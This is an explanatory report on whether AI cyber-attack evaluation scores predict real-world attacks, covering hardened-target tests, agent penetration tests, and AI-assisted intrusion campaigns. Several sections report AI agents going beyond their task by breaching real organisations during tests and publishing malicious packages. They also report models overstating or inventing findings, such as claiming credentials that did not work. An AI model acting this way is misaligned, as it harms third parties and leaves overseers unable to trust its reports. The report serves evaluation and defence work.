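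An evaluator should therefore combine results into one total only if they come from the same task version, settings and measure of success. Anyone who wants a weighted total should fix the weights before the runs, for a stated purpose such as estimating what an attack would cost, and publish the component scores as well. If a reasonable change in the weights would move the model across a capability threshold, the total isn't enough to decide whether the model has crossed it. Weakness in one skill should lower the estimate of danger only if an attacker needs that skill and can't get it elsewhere. For example, GPT-6 Astra's 52% in evasion is somewhat reassuring only for companies that monitor their networks.

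### Two findings about hardened targets

Different evaluators can also reach conclusions that seem to contradict each other. Irregular saw no successful attack by GPT-6 Astra on "fully hardened targets". In AISI's later tests, the same model took over Zero Energy, which AISI described as a hardened enterprise network, in every completed run. OpenAI's experts report that the model also broke into a hardened browser and a hardened operating system in the company's own tests.

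| | Irregular | AISI | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Real software and devices | A simulated company network | A widely used browser and an operating-system kernel |
| Meaning of "hardened" | Not defined in the assessment | Restricted administration, signed or encrypted traffic, automated protection on the machines | The browser's official release; a hardened configuration of the kernel |
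| Help from the set-up | Varied by challenge | Some Windows protections off, missing updates, unintended access to internal systems, no defenders | Source code, web access and up to 64 AI sub-agents |
| Result for GPT-6 Astra | No success on fully hardened targets | 11 of 11 completed runs | A working attack on each |

Irregular's and AISI's findings are compatible because FrontierCyber mostly tests whether a particular product resists attack, while Zero Energy tests whether a whole network does. A network of well-protected products can still be vulnerable, for example because one machine trusts another more than it should or an account has more rights than intended. AISI's network was also less hardened than designed, since it had the router error and lacked Credential Guard. The model's success against it therefore doesn't show that the model can break any well-defended product.

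Irregular's and OpenAI's findings are harder to reconcile, because both tested software products. Irregular's tests had no public internet access, whereas OpenAI gave the model web access and a team of sub-agents, and let it work on the browser for 29 hours. The model first succeeded against a version that turned out to lack some of the standard protections, and it needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. The targets may have differed too. OpenAI withholds the names of its products, and Irregular hasn't said which of its targets count as fully hardened or whether they are the same as the Elite challenges.

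The kernel attack also started with access that a remote intruder would first have to gain. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that the model began as an ordinary user of the machine and then gained full control of it.

The model's failures in Irregular's tests don't cancel its successes in OpenAI's, since a success is stronger evidence than a failure. But OpenAI describes "several" long evaluations and gives results for two products, so readers can't tell how often the model failed. The model also failed all seven of Irregular's Elite challenges, but if these are a fair sample of the hardest targets, a model able to solve up to about a third of such targets could plausibly get the same result.

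The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes AISI calling its own results "a floor, not a ceiling". It is reasonable to treat them as a floor on the models' ability, but not on their chances against a real company, because the router error and the absence of defenders made success easier.

The easiest way to resolve the remaining conflict would be for Irregular and OpenAI to exchange test conditions. Irregular could rerun its unsolved challenges with OpenAI's sub-agents and time limits, and OpenAI could let Irregular choose the next hardened products and report every attempt. The outcome matters because OpenAI refers to "hardened" systems and targets in defining its Critical level of cyber ability, but doesn't specify how hardened they must be.

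Until evaluators agree on a definition, a report should replace the word with the exact version of the product, which protections were on or off, the model's starting access, its budget, and whether anyone was watching. The pump maker could then tell which finding applies to which part of its defences. Tests like Irregular's are evidence of whether an up-to-date file-transfer server would keep intruders out, and tests like AISI's are evidence of how far intruders would get if the server failed to stop them.

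## Testing whether results hold on live and defended systems

The pump maker's security team wants to know whether a model could break into the company's network, and it can learn only part of that from a score on somebody else's simulated network. Transfer is the degree to which a test result holds for real targets and attackers. In May 2026, AISI acknowledged that its evidence on the pace of progress didn't show how models would perform "against defended enterprise systems", as quoted in Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. A few studies on live systems and a series of accidents now provide some evidence about transfer.

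### Which differences raise a score and which lower it

The last column of the table shows whether each difference makes a test score too high or too low as a guide to what an attacker could do.

| Condition | In a typical test | For a real attacker | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws | Planted, so a way in exists | A given target may have no usable flaw | Too high |
| Defenders | None, or automatic protection only | Staff may investigate and cut off access | Too high |
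| Noise | Alerts cost nothing | One alert can end the attack | Too high |
| Network size | Tens of machines | Often hundreds or thousands | Either |
| Cloud services | Usually absent | Present in most organisations | Unknown |
| Old and untidy systems | Few | Common | Mostly too low |
| Choice of target | Fixed | The attacker can pick the weakest | Too low |
| Human help | None | A person can correct the model or take over | Too low |

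How much noise lowers an attacker's chance of success depends heavily on how alert the defenders are. As an invented example, suppose an attack takes 400 commands and each has a 1% chance of getting the intruder thrown out. Only 2% of attacks would reach the end. If the chance were 0.1% per command, 67% would. Success rates from a test without defenders could therefore be roughly accurate for a neglected network but far too high for a monitored one.

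A model attacking a larger network has to search more machines, most of them useless, but it also has more chances to find a forgotten server or a reused password. Old systems are usually easier to attack too, although a model may lack the tools to operate them.

The choice of target can matter more than anything else in the table. If a model has a 3% chance of breaking into any one dental practice, that is somewhat reassuring to a practice assessing its own risk. But a criminal who uses the model against 100 practices has a 95% chance of getting into at least one, provided the attempts are independent.

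The rows don't sum to a single correction, because how much each one matters depends on the attacker. A spy who needs the pump maker's designs has to deal with that company's defenders and whatever flaws its systems have, so a score from an undefended range probably overstates the spy's chances. A gang that will extort anyone can avoid well-defended companies, so the same score may understate what the gang could do.

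Evaluators have known for some time that their tests lack defenders. In *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, Ghanem (2025) wrote that CTF tasks represent defensive monitoring poorly. In July 2026, AISI said its ranges still lacked active defenders, defensive tooling and penalties for triggering alerts. Zero Energy has since added automatic protection but no security team. AISI has announced work on ranges with active defenders, partly because undefended ranges will soon be so easy that they can't distinguish the best models.

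### AI agents and professionals on a university network

*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) compared AI agents with ten security professionals on a large university's computer science network. The network had real users and no planted flaws. It contained about 8,000 machines in 12 subnets, most of them running Unix-based systems, with a few Windows computers and various embedded devices.

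Each professional received $2,000, a student-level account and a virtual machine with hacking tools. The researchers asked for at least ten hours of work, spread over up to four days. The agents used the same kind of machine. One agent, ARTEMIS, was the researchers' own scaffold, in which a supervising model assigns work to sub-agents and a separate module checks findings before submission. ARTEMIS ran for 16 hours, but only the first ten hours counted.

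Every valid finding earned points for how hard the flaw was to detect and exploit, plus 1 to 8 points for its severity. A tester who confirmed a flaw without exploiting it received no exploitation points and was penalized a fifth of what they were worth. For example, a flaw with 4 points for detection, 5 for exploitation and 5 for severity would earn 14 points if exploited and 8 if only confirmed.

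| Tester | Valid reports | Severity points | Difficulty points | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best professional | 13 of 13 | 44 | 67.4 | 111.4 |
| ARTEMIS, mix of models | 9 of 11 | 54 | 41.2 | 95.2 |
| Second-best professional | 8 of 8 | 45 | 45.0 | 90.0 |
| ARTEMIS with GPT-5 | 6 of 11 | 29 | 24.2 | 53.2 |
| Codex with GPT-5 | 4 of 7 | 26 | 12.6 | 38.6 |
| Lowest-scoring professional | 3 of 3 | 13 | 12.4 | 25.4 |
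| CyAgent with Claude Sonnet 4 | 4 of 7 | 13 | 10.6 | 23.6 |
| CyAgent with GPT-5 | 4 of 5 | 12 | 7.4 | 19.4 |

ARTEMIS with a mix of models came second, ahead of nine of the ten professionals. An attacker gains nothing from using a difficult method, so severity alone may be a better measure of danger than a score that also rewards difficulty. ARTEMIS would also have come second on severity alone, behind a professional who placed fourth overall.

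Three other agents found nothing. Claude Code and MAPTA refused the task, although ARTEMIS ran on the same models without a refusal. Incalmo, which was built for attacks across several machines, got stuck in early reconnaissance. Anyone who had tested only these three would have concluded that AI posed no threat to the network.

#### False reports and cost

Only two of the professionals' 71 reports were invalid, compared with seven of the 22 made by the two versions of ARTEMIS. In one case, ARTEMIS claimed to have logged in with default passwords because the server had returned a normal page, which was in fact the login page again. The scoring formula doesn't deduct points for false reports, so the totals somewhat overstate how useful the agents would be to a client. False reports matter less to an attacker, who learns of the mistake when the next step fails, though the wasted attempts may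 attract attention.

Lin and colleagues note that some versions of ARTEMIS cost $18 an hour, compared with $60 for a professional. The $18 version ran on GPT-5 alone, and little more than half of its reports were correct. The version that came second cost $59 an hour. Over the ten scored hours, that works out to about $30 per valid finding for the $18 version, $66 for the $59 version and $87 for the average professional. These figures leave out the time of the people who watched the agents and checked their reports.

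#### What the test scores had missed

On Cybench's CTF tasks, GPT-5 scored 48.6% in the ARTEMIS scaffold and 45.9% in the CyAgent scaffold, a difference that Lin and colleagues attribute to chance. On the live network, the same model scored 53.2 points in ARTEMIS and 19.4 in CyAgent. CyAgent stopped after less than two hours and mostly reported what a routine scan would show, while ARTEMIS kept notes, followed several leads at once and worked for the full period. A scaffold has little opportunity to use these strengths in a CTF task with one machine. A developer choosing between the two scaffolds based on Cybench would have had no reason to prefer ARTEMIS and would have underestimated what GPT-5 could do on a large network.

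The researchers then gave the GPT-5 version of ARTEMIS hints of varying detail about four flaws that people had found but ARTEMIS had missed. It found each flaw at least once. This suggests that finding promising leads was harder for it than exploiting them, so a person who gave it hints could get more from it than its unaided score implies.

Quirks of the real network favored the professionals in one case and ARTEMIS in another. Eight of the ten professionals found a serious flaw in a remote-control tool with a graphical interface, which ARTEMIS struggled to operate. But ARTEMIS broke into an outdated server that people had given up on because their browsers refused to open it. A test built from a list of typical machines would probably have left out both the tool and the server.

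The study doesn't show how the results would change against active defenders, because the university's IT staff knew about the test and approved flagged actions that they would otherwise have blocked. Ten hours is also short for a professional test, which usually lasts one or two weeks. The study had only ten people and one scored run of each version of ARTEMIS, so the ranking could easily change in a repeat. The models date from 2025, so newer ones would probably do better, but the mismatch between the Cybench and live scores doesn't depend on the models being current.

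### PACEbench: more machines, then firewalls

A live network doesn't let researchers add or remove difficulties at will. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *PACEbench*, tried to do this with simulated systems and known vulnerabilities. The benchmark has four types of challenge:

- a single machine with a known flaw (17 challenges, which between 30% and 86% of human practitioners had solved);
- several machines, an undisclosed number of them vulnerable, usually mixed with fully updated ones;
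- chains, in which the model has to take over one machine to reach the next;
- a flawed web application behind an up-to-date web application firewall, which filters out suspicious requests.

The models had five attempts at each challenge, and one success was enough. The table shows three of the seven models tested.

| Model | Single machine | Several machines | Chain | Behind a firewall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
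| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41% | 26% | 27% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 29% | 21% | 0% | 0% |
| o4-mini | 29% | 16% | 7% | 0% |

All three models scored lower when they had to find the vulnerable machine. Two of them scored lower on a chain than on several machines, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet did not. The columns contain different challenges, so harder flaws could explain part of each drop. One flaw appeared in two settings, which allows a cleaner comparison. Several models exploited it on a single machine, but none did when it was on one of several machines.

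No model got past a firewall. The challenges used the latest versions of three popular firewalls, none with a published weakness, so a model would have had to find a new bypass. Nobody knew whether one existed, which makes this failure as ambiguous as one on an open-path task. Running each application with its firewall switched off would at least show whether the model could exploit the flaw in the application itself. The challenges also tested only one kind of defence, since a firewall doesn't investigate strange behaviour or disconnect an intruder who has already got in.

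Liu, Huang and colleagues concluded that the models didn't yet pose a general threat. That was reasonable in 2025, but it is weak evidence about current models. About a year later, the automatic protection in Zero Energy didn't stop GPT-6.2 Astra in any of its 12 runs.

The scaffold also affected scores. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 65% higher overall in the researchers' own scaffold than in an existing one, while using 28% more tokens. Scores may therefore drop from one type of challenge to the next because the scaffold loses track of a larger network, and an attacker could replace that scaffold.

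### Tests on working government systems

Most of the ranges had no cloud services, but AISI could test models against its own cloud system. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes a two-week exercise on a staging copy of the institute's research platform, which runs on Amazon's cloud. The copy held no real data, but it had the same detection systems as the live version. The models started with an ordinary researcher's access and tried to reach other people's data or gain more permissions.

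AISI used several models and three methods:

| Method | Human effort | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A coding agent reviews the source code | Little to start, most in total | The most "high" and "critical" reports, many of them exaggerated or not exploitable |
| An agent attacks the staging system by itself | More preparation | A five-step route to other users' data |
| A security researcher directs the model and approves each action | Constant attention | The same underlying misconfiguration |

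One model found the five-step route using less than £150 in tokens, and the whole project used less than £1,000. AISI's engineers had not known about the misconfiguration that made the route possible, and they thought a routine review was unlikely to have found it. The successful attack is good evidence that at least some of the ability seen on ranges carries over to cloud systems. But AISI tested only one platform, and the models began inside it, so the test did not show whether they could break in from outside.

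In the exercise, a basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the autonomous agent's activity, and a more advanced one flagged some of it, including repeated attempts to obtain credentials. AISI doesn't report whether the alerts came early enough for someone to stop the five-step attack. An evaluator could find out without new runs by comparing when each alert came with when the agent reached the data.

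The Government Cyber Coordination Centre's *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes a larger exercise on the published code of nine UK government organisations. Over a month, teams using frontier models found 407 weaknesses for £13,000 in tokens, or about £32 per weakness. Some would have let outsiders bypass a login or run their own code. Others were already known and offset by other protections. People still had to check the findings, and the models produced them much faster than anyone could do so.

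The 407 findings are weaknesses in published code rather than break-ins, so they can't serve as a success rate for attacks. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre also warns that a high benchmark score doesn't necessarily mean a model will find real vulnerabilities. In its experience, several leading models scanned code about equally well when the teams divided the work sensibly. This fits the university study, where changing the scaffold nearly tripled GPT-5's score.

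### Breaches of real organisations during tests

In 2026, models also attacked live systems that nobody had meant to test. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models broke into the systems of three organisations during tests in an environment run by Irregular. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but they did have access. In the most serious case, a model reached a database with several hundred rows of a company's working data. In another, 15 outside systems ran a malicious package that a model had published, and the model obtained a security company's credentials.

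The techniques were basic, such as exploiting weak passwords. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic had reached had noticed the intrusion. This supports the idea that a model can do damage without defeating strong defences if it can find a weak target.

OpenAI, Meta and Google also disclosed breaches in Irregular's tests. Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’* reports that Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, attributed the incidents to a configuration error and time pressure. SC Media reports that in OpenAI's case, a fictional target shared its name with a real website, and the model exploited the real site.

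The attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, happened separately, during OpenAI's own tests. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents ran code on dozens of the company's servers, gained full control of one and obtained a limited amount of private data. The attack was much more demanding than those Anthropic described because the agents used previously unknown flaws. The agents also shared discoveries across runs that were supposed to be separate. A test that scores each run by itself would not measure what agents can do together.

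Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, four days before OpenAI traced it to its own agents. In India, by contrast, none of the affected organisations detected the intrusions themselves, and the AI companies had to tell them, according to the national cybersecurity agency (Geo News, *Rogue AI agents broke into Indian firms' live systems, says govt*, 2026).

#### Why these cases give no success rate

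Anthropic found breaches in six of the 141,006 runs it reviewed, or about one in 23,500. This rate doesn't measure Claude's chance of breaking into a real company, because most of the runs never attacked one and the review didn't count failed attempts on real systems. In one run, the model scanned about 9,000 targets before it broke into one company. One in 9,000 isn't a success rate either, since a scan is not a serious attempt to break in.

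The targets weren't a representative sample of companies. Some were attacked because of their names, and a model searching for any way forward will tend to reach companies with poor security. The known cases also may not include every breach. Martin (2026), in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*, reports that in August the firm declined to say whether other clients had been affected. Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, reports that Google made its disclosure in September, although Irregular had told all four developers in late July. The share of victims who noticed is also uncertain, because a company that stopped an intruder early may never appear on a list of breaches.

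It is also unclear how closely the models' behaviour matches what an attacker would get from them. They ran without the safeguards that ordinary customers face, which Anthropic says would have blocked this behaviour. Most of the time, the models also believed that the targets were part of an exercise. One stopped when it concluded that its target was real, and an attacker would have to prevent or work around that.

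AISI's incident of July 2026 comes closer to a count, because the institute published the number of runs and described failures. Agents took unauthorised action on the internet in nine of 43 runs with Mythos 5 and one of 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures measure how often agents went beyond their task, not how often an attack would succeed. The most serious attempts failed. The maintainer refused the malicious code, and a member of the public who distrusted it opened it only in an isolated environment. But AISI notes that several attempts nearly succeeded, and that human vigilance stopped them rather than a technical barrier.

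The breaches show that AI systems can succeed outside a test, both against weak targets and, in Hugging Face's case, through previously unknown flaws. Estimating how often they would succeed requires an experiment in which researchers choose the targets beforehand and count the failures.

### Designing a transfer study

When a model succeeds on a range and fails on a live network, the evaluator often can't tell why, because many things changed at once. For tests of AI agents that defend networks, *ARENA* (Barbieri, Ferraz and colleagues, 2026) proposes separating five parts: the attack, the environment, the observations available to the agent, the agent itself and the rules it must follow. The evaluator can then change one part and keep the others fixed.

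In the experiment, two simple agents monitor the same simulated ransomware attack, which has five malicious stages mixed with harmless activity. Only the format of the attack records changes. Both agents detect all five stages in each of the three formats. But the third format splits related information across several rows, and there one agent can identify the responsible program for only three stages. The other agent joins the rows and identifies all five, so the first agent had the evidence it needed but failed to connect it. A test that measured only detection would have given both agents perfect scores.

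The experiment is small and its two agents follow fixed rules, so it shows how the method works more than how language models behave. Barbieri and colleagues also designed it for defence, but the same five parts could be set up for an attacking model, as in the table, which uses an invented copy of the pump maker's network.

| Part | Baseline | One possible change |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | Copy the designs, starting from an employee's account | Start outside the network |
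| Environment | 20 machines, with software that records alerts but nobody watching | Add a security team that can disconnect machines |
| Observations | The model sees only what its tools return | Tell it whenever it sets off an alert |
| Agent | One model in one scaffold | Add a person who may send one suggestion an hour |
| Rules | 100 million tokens, and alerts have no consequences | The first serious alert ends the run |

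The evaluator should do a separate set of runs for each change to the environment, including further changes such as adding cloud services, old machines or several hundred ordinary computers.

The evaluator can also use the baseline runs to make a first estimate of the effect of noise, by counting how many successful runs would have ended early if the first serious alert had stopped them. This may overstate the effect, because a model that knows about the rule could behave more quietly. Comparing the estimate with runs under the actual rule would show whether the model can adapt.

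An 80% chance of detecting a drop in the success rate from 80% to 50% requires about 39 runs per condition, or 234 runs for the baseline and five changes. At $168 each, the median cost of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs on Zero Energy, these would cost about $39,000, which is modest for a range that takes months to build. The runs should cover the same several networks in every condition, because a security team might make a large difference on one layout and none on another.

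Changing one condition at a time can miss effects that appear only in combination. Suppose a model succeeds in 90% of baseline runs, 60% with a security team and 75% with several hundred extra machines. If the two effects were independent, the model would succeed about 50% of the time with both. A result of 20% would suggest that searching a large network gives the team more chances to notice the model. The study should therefore include some runs with all the realistic conditions together.

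#### From the range to real organisations

A final stage on live networks would show how well results on the range predict results on real networks. The evaluator could draw organisations at random from a defined group, such as medium-sized manufacturers, and ask for permission to test them. If the model got into 6 of 30, the success rate for similar organisations would probably lie between 10% and 37%. If it got into none, the true rate could still be almost 10%. Companies that agree may have better security than those that refuse, so the evaluator should report how many refused.

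The university study is a model for doing this safely. A researcher watched every agent throughout and could stop it, while someone from the IT department monitored the network. The rules prohibited destructive actions, and the university repaired the flaws before publication. Such a test would be more informative about defended systems if the organisation's management knew about it but most of its security team didn't, so that the team responded as it would to any intruder. A small group would still need the power to stop the test and should record each intervention, because an attack that the group allowed to continue shouldn't count as having got past the defenders.

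## Comparing test results with what attackers have done

Recorded attacks are another check on test results. If tests show that models can carry out some step of an attack, attackers should eventually be found using them for it. The tests have a gap if attackers use models for something that no test measured. Published accounts of attacks rarely give all four facts needed for a proper comparison: which model the attackers used, what access they started with, which steps the model carried out and how much people helped.

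### What the records leave out

Developers see only what their own users do, and stolen accounts make it harder to tell who those users are. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, describes attackers who stole API keys (passwords that let software use a model) from paying customers, which made the attackers' activity look like the customers'. One criminal group sold cheap access to Claude but secretly sent the requests to a different model, so attackers may be wrong about which model they used.

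Investigators who don't run the model have to infer that AI was involved. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) described the first zero-day exploit that Google believed an attacker had developed with AI. The script was full of tutorial-style comments and included an invented severity score, both typical of AI-written code. Google had high confidence that the attacker had used an AI model, but didn't think it was Gemini. Tidying the code would have removed these clues. Google may also have stopped the planned attacks before they began, so the case is better evidence of what criminals had prepared than of what they achieved.

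Published cases aren't typical either, because Anthropic picks the most notable and novel ones. A broader source is Anthropic's analysis of 832 accounts it banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), 67.3% of these accounts, or about 560, had used AI to write malware. But the analysis includes only people Anthropic caught, so attackers may have had an ability for months before the first report of its use.

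### The GTG-1002 campaign

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a spying campaign by a group it calls GTG-1002, which it believes is sponsored by the Chinese state. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that the group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

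The operators had built a framework that gave tasks to several copies of Claude Code at once. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from reconnaissance to exploitation, using stolen credentials and deciding which data to keep. The model scanned networks, wrote exploits, tested credentials, moved between machines and sorted the stolen data. It relied mostly on standard open-source hacking tools.

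Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, based on the speed, number and pattern of requests. The percentage depends on what counts as work. In Anthropic's example of one break-in, Claude worked for one to four hours and the operator for two to ten minutes, so Claude did 86% to 99% of the work measured by time. Its share of the important decisions was much lower. The share of work Claude did also doesn't equal the share of costs it saved, because the steps that people kept may have needed the scarcest skills.

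The campaign doesn't give a reliable success rate. If the "handful" was four, the rate was about 13%, and the true rate for similar attacks could plausibly be from 5% to 30%. Anthropic also banned the group's accounts over the ten days after it began investigating, and the campaign might have got further without the bans.

Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up. It claimed to have credentials that didn't work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check its results. ARTEMIS made similar mistakes on the university network. CTF tasks largely hide this weakness because a false claim carries no penalty.

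Outsiders can't verify much of this account. Anthropic names no victims and no model version, gives no evidence for the link to the Chinese state, and publishes no technical traces that other companies could look for in their own logs. Anthropic called the attack "largely executed without human intervention". Irregular read the same facts more cautiously, as the work of a skilled team that had become faster and more effective, and considered the models still too unreliable for fully autonomous campaigns. Anthropic is a client of Irregular, so Irregular's opinion isn't entirely independent.

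### Threat reports from 2026

Anthropic's 2026 report says that the way GTG-1002 worked has since spread to every class of attacker the company investigated. The table compares the GTG-1002 campaign with three newer ones.

| Campaign | Attackers, according to Anthropic | Organisations targeted | Reported successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002 | Chinese state-sponsored group | About 30 | A handful |
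| GTG-20006 | Russian espionage group | More than 20 | Email records from at least eight |
| GTG-10007 | Chinese-speaking group, including two computing undergraduates | About 50 | Three described |
| GTG-50029 | One French-speaking activist | 42 | Internal access to at least 14 |

The activist got into at least a third of the targets, probably a larger share than GTG-1002 did. Factors other than ability could explain why one person with a model may have succeeded more often than a state-backed team. The activist attacked political parties, media outlets and think tanks, which may have had weaker security than large technology companies. The activist probably also used newer models, and the campaign ran for longer than the ten days GTG-1002 had after Anthropic noticed it.

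A second observer can make a case more credible. Microsoft published its own report in July 2026 on the methods that GTG-20006 used to steal data and deliver malware through hotel Wi-Fi networks. Other defenders can also check their logs for the technical traces that Anthropic's report includes for several of the campaigns.

The attackers mostly used familiar methods, such as stolen credentials, phishing and known vulnerabilities, but worked much faster. In one case they went from a single stolen token to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. People still chose the targets, reviewed the results and decided how to make money from them. Anthropic notes that a person directed every step of several of the most serious intrusions, so a model's autonomy is a poor measure of the damage it can help cause.

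Google's reports describe a similar change. In February 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that AI had made attackers more productive at reconnaissance, malware development and deceiving people. By November, attackers were using publicly available agent frameworks in live intrusions. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) reports that these frameworks can find and exploit simple flaws and adjust to a target's responses, but leave traces that make them easier to catch. The FBI issued an alert about one of them, ARTEX. The FBI statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Google Finds Hackers Using AI Agents To Launch Attacks* (2026) says criminals have used ARTEX since at least August 2026 and warns that it lets people with little technical skill run complex attacks on several targets at once.

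Google also reported the first case of a system finding and exploiting flaws without a human in the loop. Its analysts had found a server running a framework called exploit_agent, which compares web applications before and after a patch, works out what the patch fixed, then writes an exploit and launches it. The server held data stolen from victims, but Help Net Security doesn't report how many of the exploits worked or whether the data came from them. Google found the framework only because its operator had left the server open, so similar systems may be running unseen.

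In November, the UK's NCSC said of its own incidents that automated attacks had compromised some systems and caused "downtime to some services" (quoted in Whitehouse, 2026, *CTO at NCSC Summary*). The attackers exploited no new kinds of weakness. Their tools gave them speed and persistence at low cost, but no abilities that a typical attacker lacked.

The quoted passage is official support for the general claim that attacks by AI agents have caused outages, but it names no organisation, so it can't confirm that AI caused any particular outage. Press reports that call an outage "AI-powered" remain unproven until the victim or a public authority explains how the attackers worked.

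#### Counts of exploited flaws

Researchers can use vulnerability statistics without identifying the model in each attack, but it is then harder to establish what caused a change. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) concludes that AI is measurably changing how fast people find and exploit flaws. Help Net Security reports that disclosures and exploits nearly doubled between January and August 2026, and that zero-day exploits rose from an average of 8 a month in 2025 to 22 in August.

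IT-Administrator's *Google warnt* also reports a monthly average of 11 for 2026. If that average covers January to August, the other seven months averaged about nine, barely more than in 2025. One exceptional month is weak evidence of a trend, and defenders may have detected more of the attacks. The larger rise in disclosures includes flaws that defenders found with AI.

Not every published exploit is a threat. After the developers of the programming language PHP fixed two flaws on 21 October, hundreds of supposed exploits that didn't work appeared online, and defenders had to check them. Anyone who counted them as attacks would overestimate what models had contributed.

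### A dated comparison

The next table compares the first clear test result for each ability with the first credible report of attackers using it. Both columns give publication dates, although the tests and attacks took place earlier. "Missed" means the main test suites described earlier don't measure the ability directly.

| Ability | First clear test result | First credible report of use | Did the tests give warning? |
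|---|---|---|---|
| Writing malware | March 2025: Gemini 2.0 Flash solves 30% of malware tasks | August 2025: a criminal sells AI-generated ransomware | Led by five months |
| Doing most of an intrusion, with people approving key steps | April 2026: Claude Mythos Preview completes The Last Ones unaided | November 2025: GTG-1002 | Lagged by five months |
| Sorting stolen data by value | Not measured | November 2025: GTG-1002 | Missed |
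| Malware that changes its behaviour while running | Not measured | November 2025: Google reports it in active operations | Missed |
| Finding new flaws | 2025: CyberGym runs uncover 34 zero-days | May 2026: Google's zero-day case | Led by at least four months |
| Turning a repair into an exploit | May 2026: Mythos Preview succeeds on 18 of ExploitBench's 41 flaws | November 2026: exploit_agent | Led by about six months |
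| Taking over a hardened network unaided | December 2026: two models solve Zero Energy | None in the threat reports above | Led |

The ransomware case comes from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025), which describes a seller with only basic coding skills. The report of self-altering malware comes from Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025).

The tests did not provide timely warning of the GTG-1002 campaign because they measured whether a model could complete an attack alone. Google's Gemini 3 Pro failed all 13 of its end-to-end tasks in late 2025. At about the same time, Anthropic described the campaign, in which a model from a developer other than Google did most of the work and people made the key decisions. The results are compatible, but a reader who saw only the Gemini result would have expected real intrusions of this kind to be further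 off. An evaluator could have detected this capability by letting a person approve or correct each stage of the test.

Tests of single skills were a better guide. Shortly before it disclosed the campaign, Anthropic had argued that models had become useful to attackers, based on evaluations in which their cyber abilities had doubled in six months. The jump in scores on Irregular's hard private tasks and the partial successes on PACEbench's attack chains that year also suggested this. GTG-1002 would have been less surprising to someone who considered these results and assumed that skilled people would direct the models, though some of this evidence appeared only after the campaign had begun.

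Even when a test shows an ability before attackers are seen using it, the test may measure a different skill from the one they go on to use. Models usually earn credit on CyberGym by crashing a program through a memory error. The zero-day that Google reported in May 2026 was a logic flaw in a web-based administration tool, which let someone with a valid password skip the second login check without crashing the program. CyberGym had shown that models could find new flaws, but a higher score wouldn't necessarily mean that a model was better at finding this kind.

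ExploitBench is a closer match for exploit_agent, because both give the model a patch and require a working exploit. The main difference is that exploit_agent targets popular web applications, which are probably easier to attack than the heavily tested browser JavaScript engine in ExploitBench. A similar test on web software might therefore have given earlier warning.

Attackers also used models for tasks that test suites mostly leave out. GTG-1002's model had the most autonomy when searching databases and sorting stolen information, but The Last Ones ends once the data has been copied out. GTG-20006 automated much of its phishing and had agents monitor whether security products detected its malware and keep modifying it until it went undetected. Some suites test evasion, but a single attempt doesn't show how easily an attacker can repeat the process each time defenders learn to detect the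 malware.

Seven comparisons are too few to calculate a typical delay between test and use. Even with a six-month lead, defenders may have had less than six months to prepare, because the operator of exploit_agent may have been running it long before Google found the server.

### How much people gain

A successful attack or test does not show uplift by itself. In its 2026 report, Anthropic defines uplift as how much more harm attackers caused with AI than without it, and judges it by speed, scale and depth. These are reasonable criteria, but the report has no comparison group. Some of the criminals it describes were suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for several large data thefts. They might have broken into some of the same companies without AI, though perhaps more slowly.

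In 2024, Meta's CyberSecEval 3 tested whether Llama 3 405B made people better at hacking. Meta staff volunteers attacked simulated targets with and without the model's help, which produced no statistically significant improvement. That result is now mainly of historical interest because the model was a chatbot that advised people rather than an agent that acted for them. RAND's later chatbot study also found no significant uplift, and the retest of its tasks with Claude Code had no human participants.

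The same agent can provide different uplift to different people. Suppose, hypothetically, that an agent solves 60% of a set of tasks by itself. A novice who could solve 5% alone might gain up to 55 percentage points just by starting the agent and letting it work. An expert who could already solve 70% might solve no more tasks but save several days. A third person might do worse than the agent alone by interrupting a sound approach or believing a false report from it.

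A controlled study of current AI agents would randomly assign people to work with or without an agent, and analyse novices and professionals separately. It would measure time and cost as well as success. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in success from 20% to 40%, the study would need about 80 people in each group, or 320 in total across both skill levels. An evaluator who can't recruit that many could study only novices and have each person attempt several tasks, though adding tasks helps less than adding people.

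A third group, in which the agent works alone from a fixed prompt, would show whether people improve on what the agent can do by itself. If people using the agent do no better than the agent alone, an autonomous test is a good substitute for a human study at that skill level. If they do much better, autonomous scores understate the danger from human attackers.

### Why ability may not turn into use

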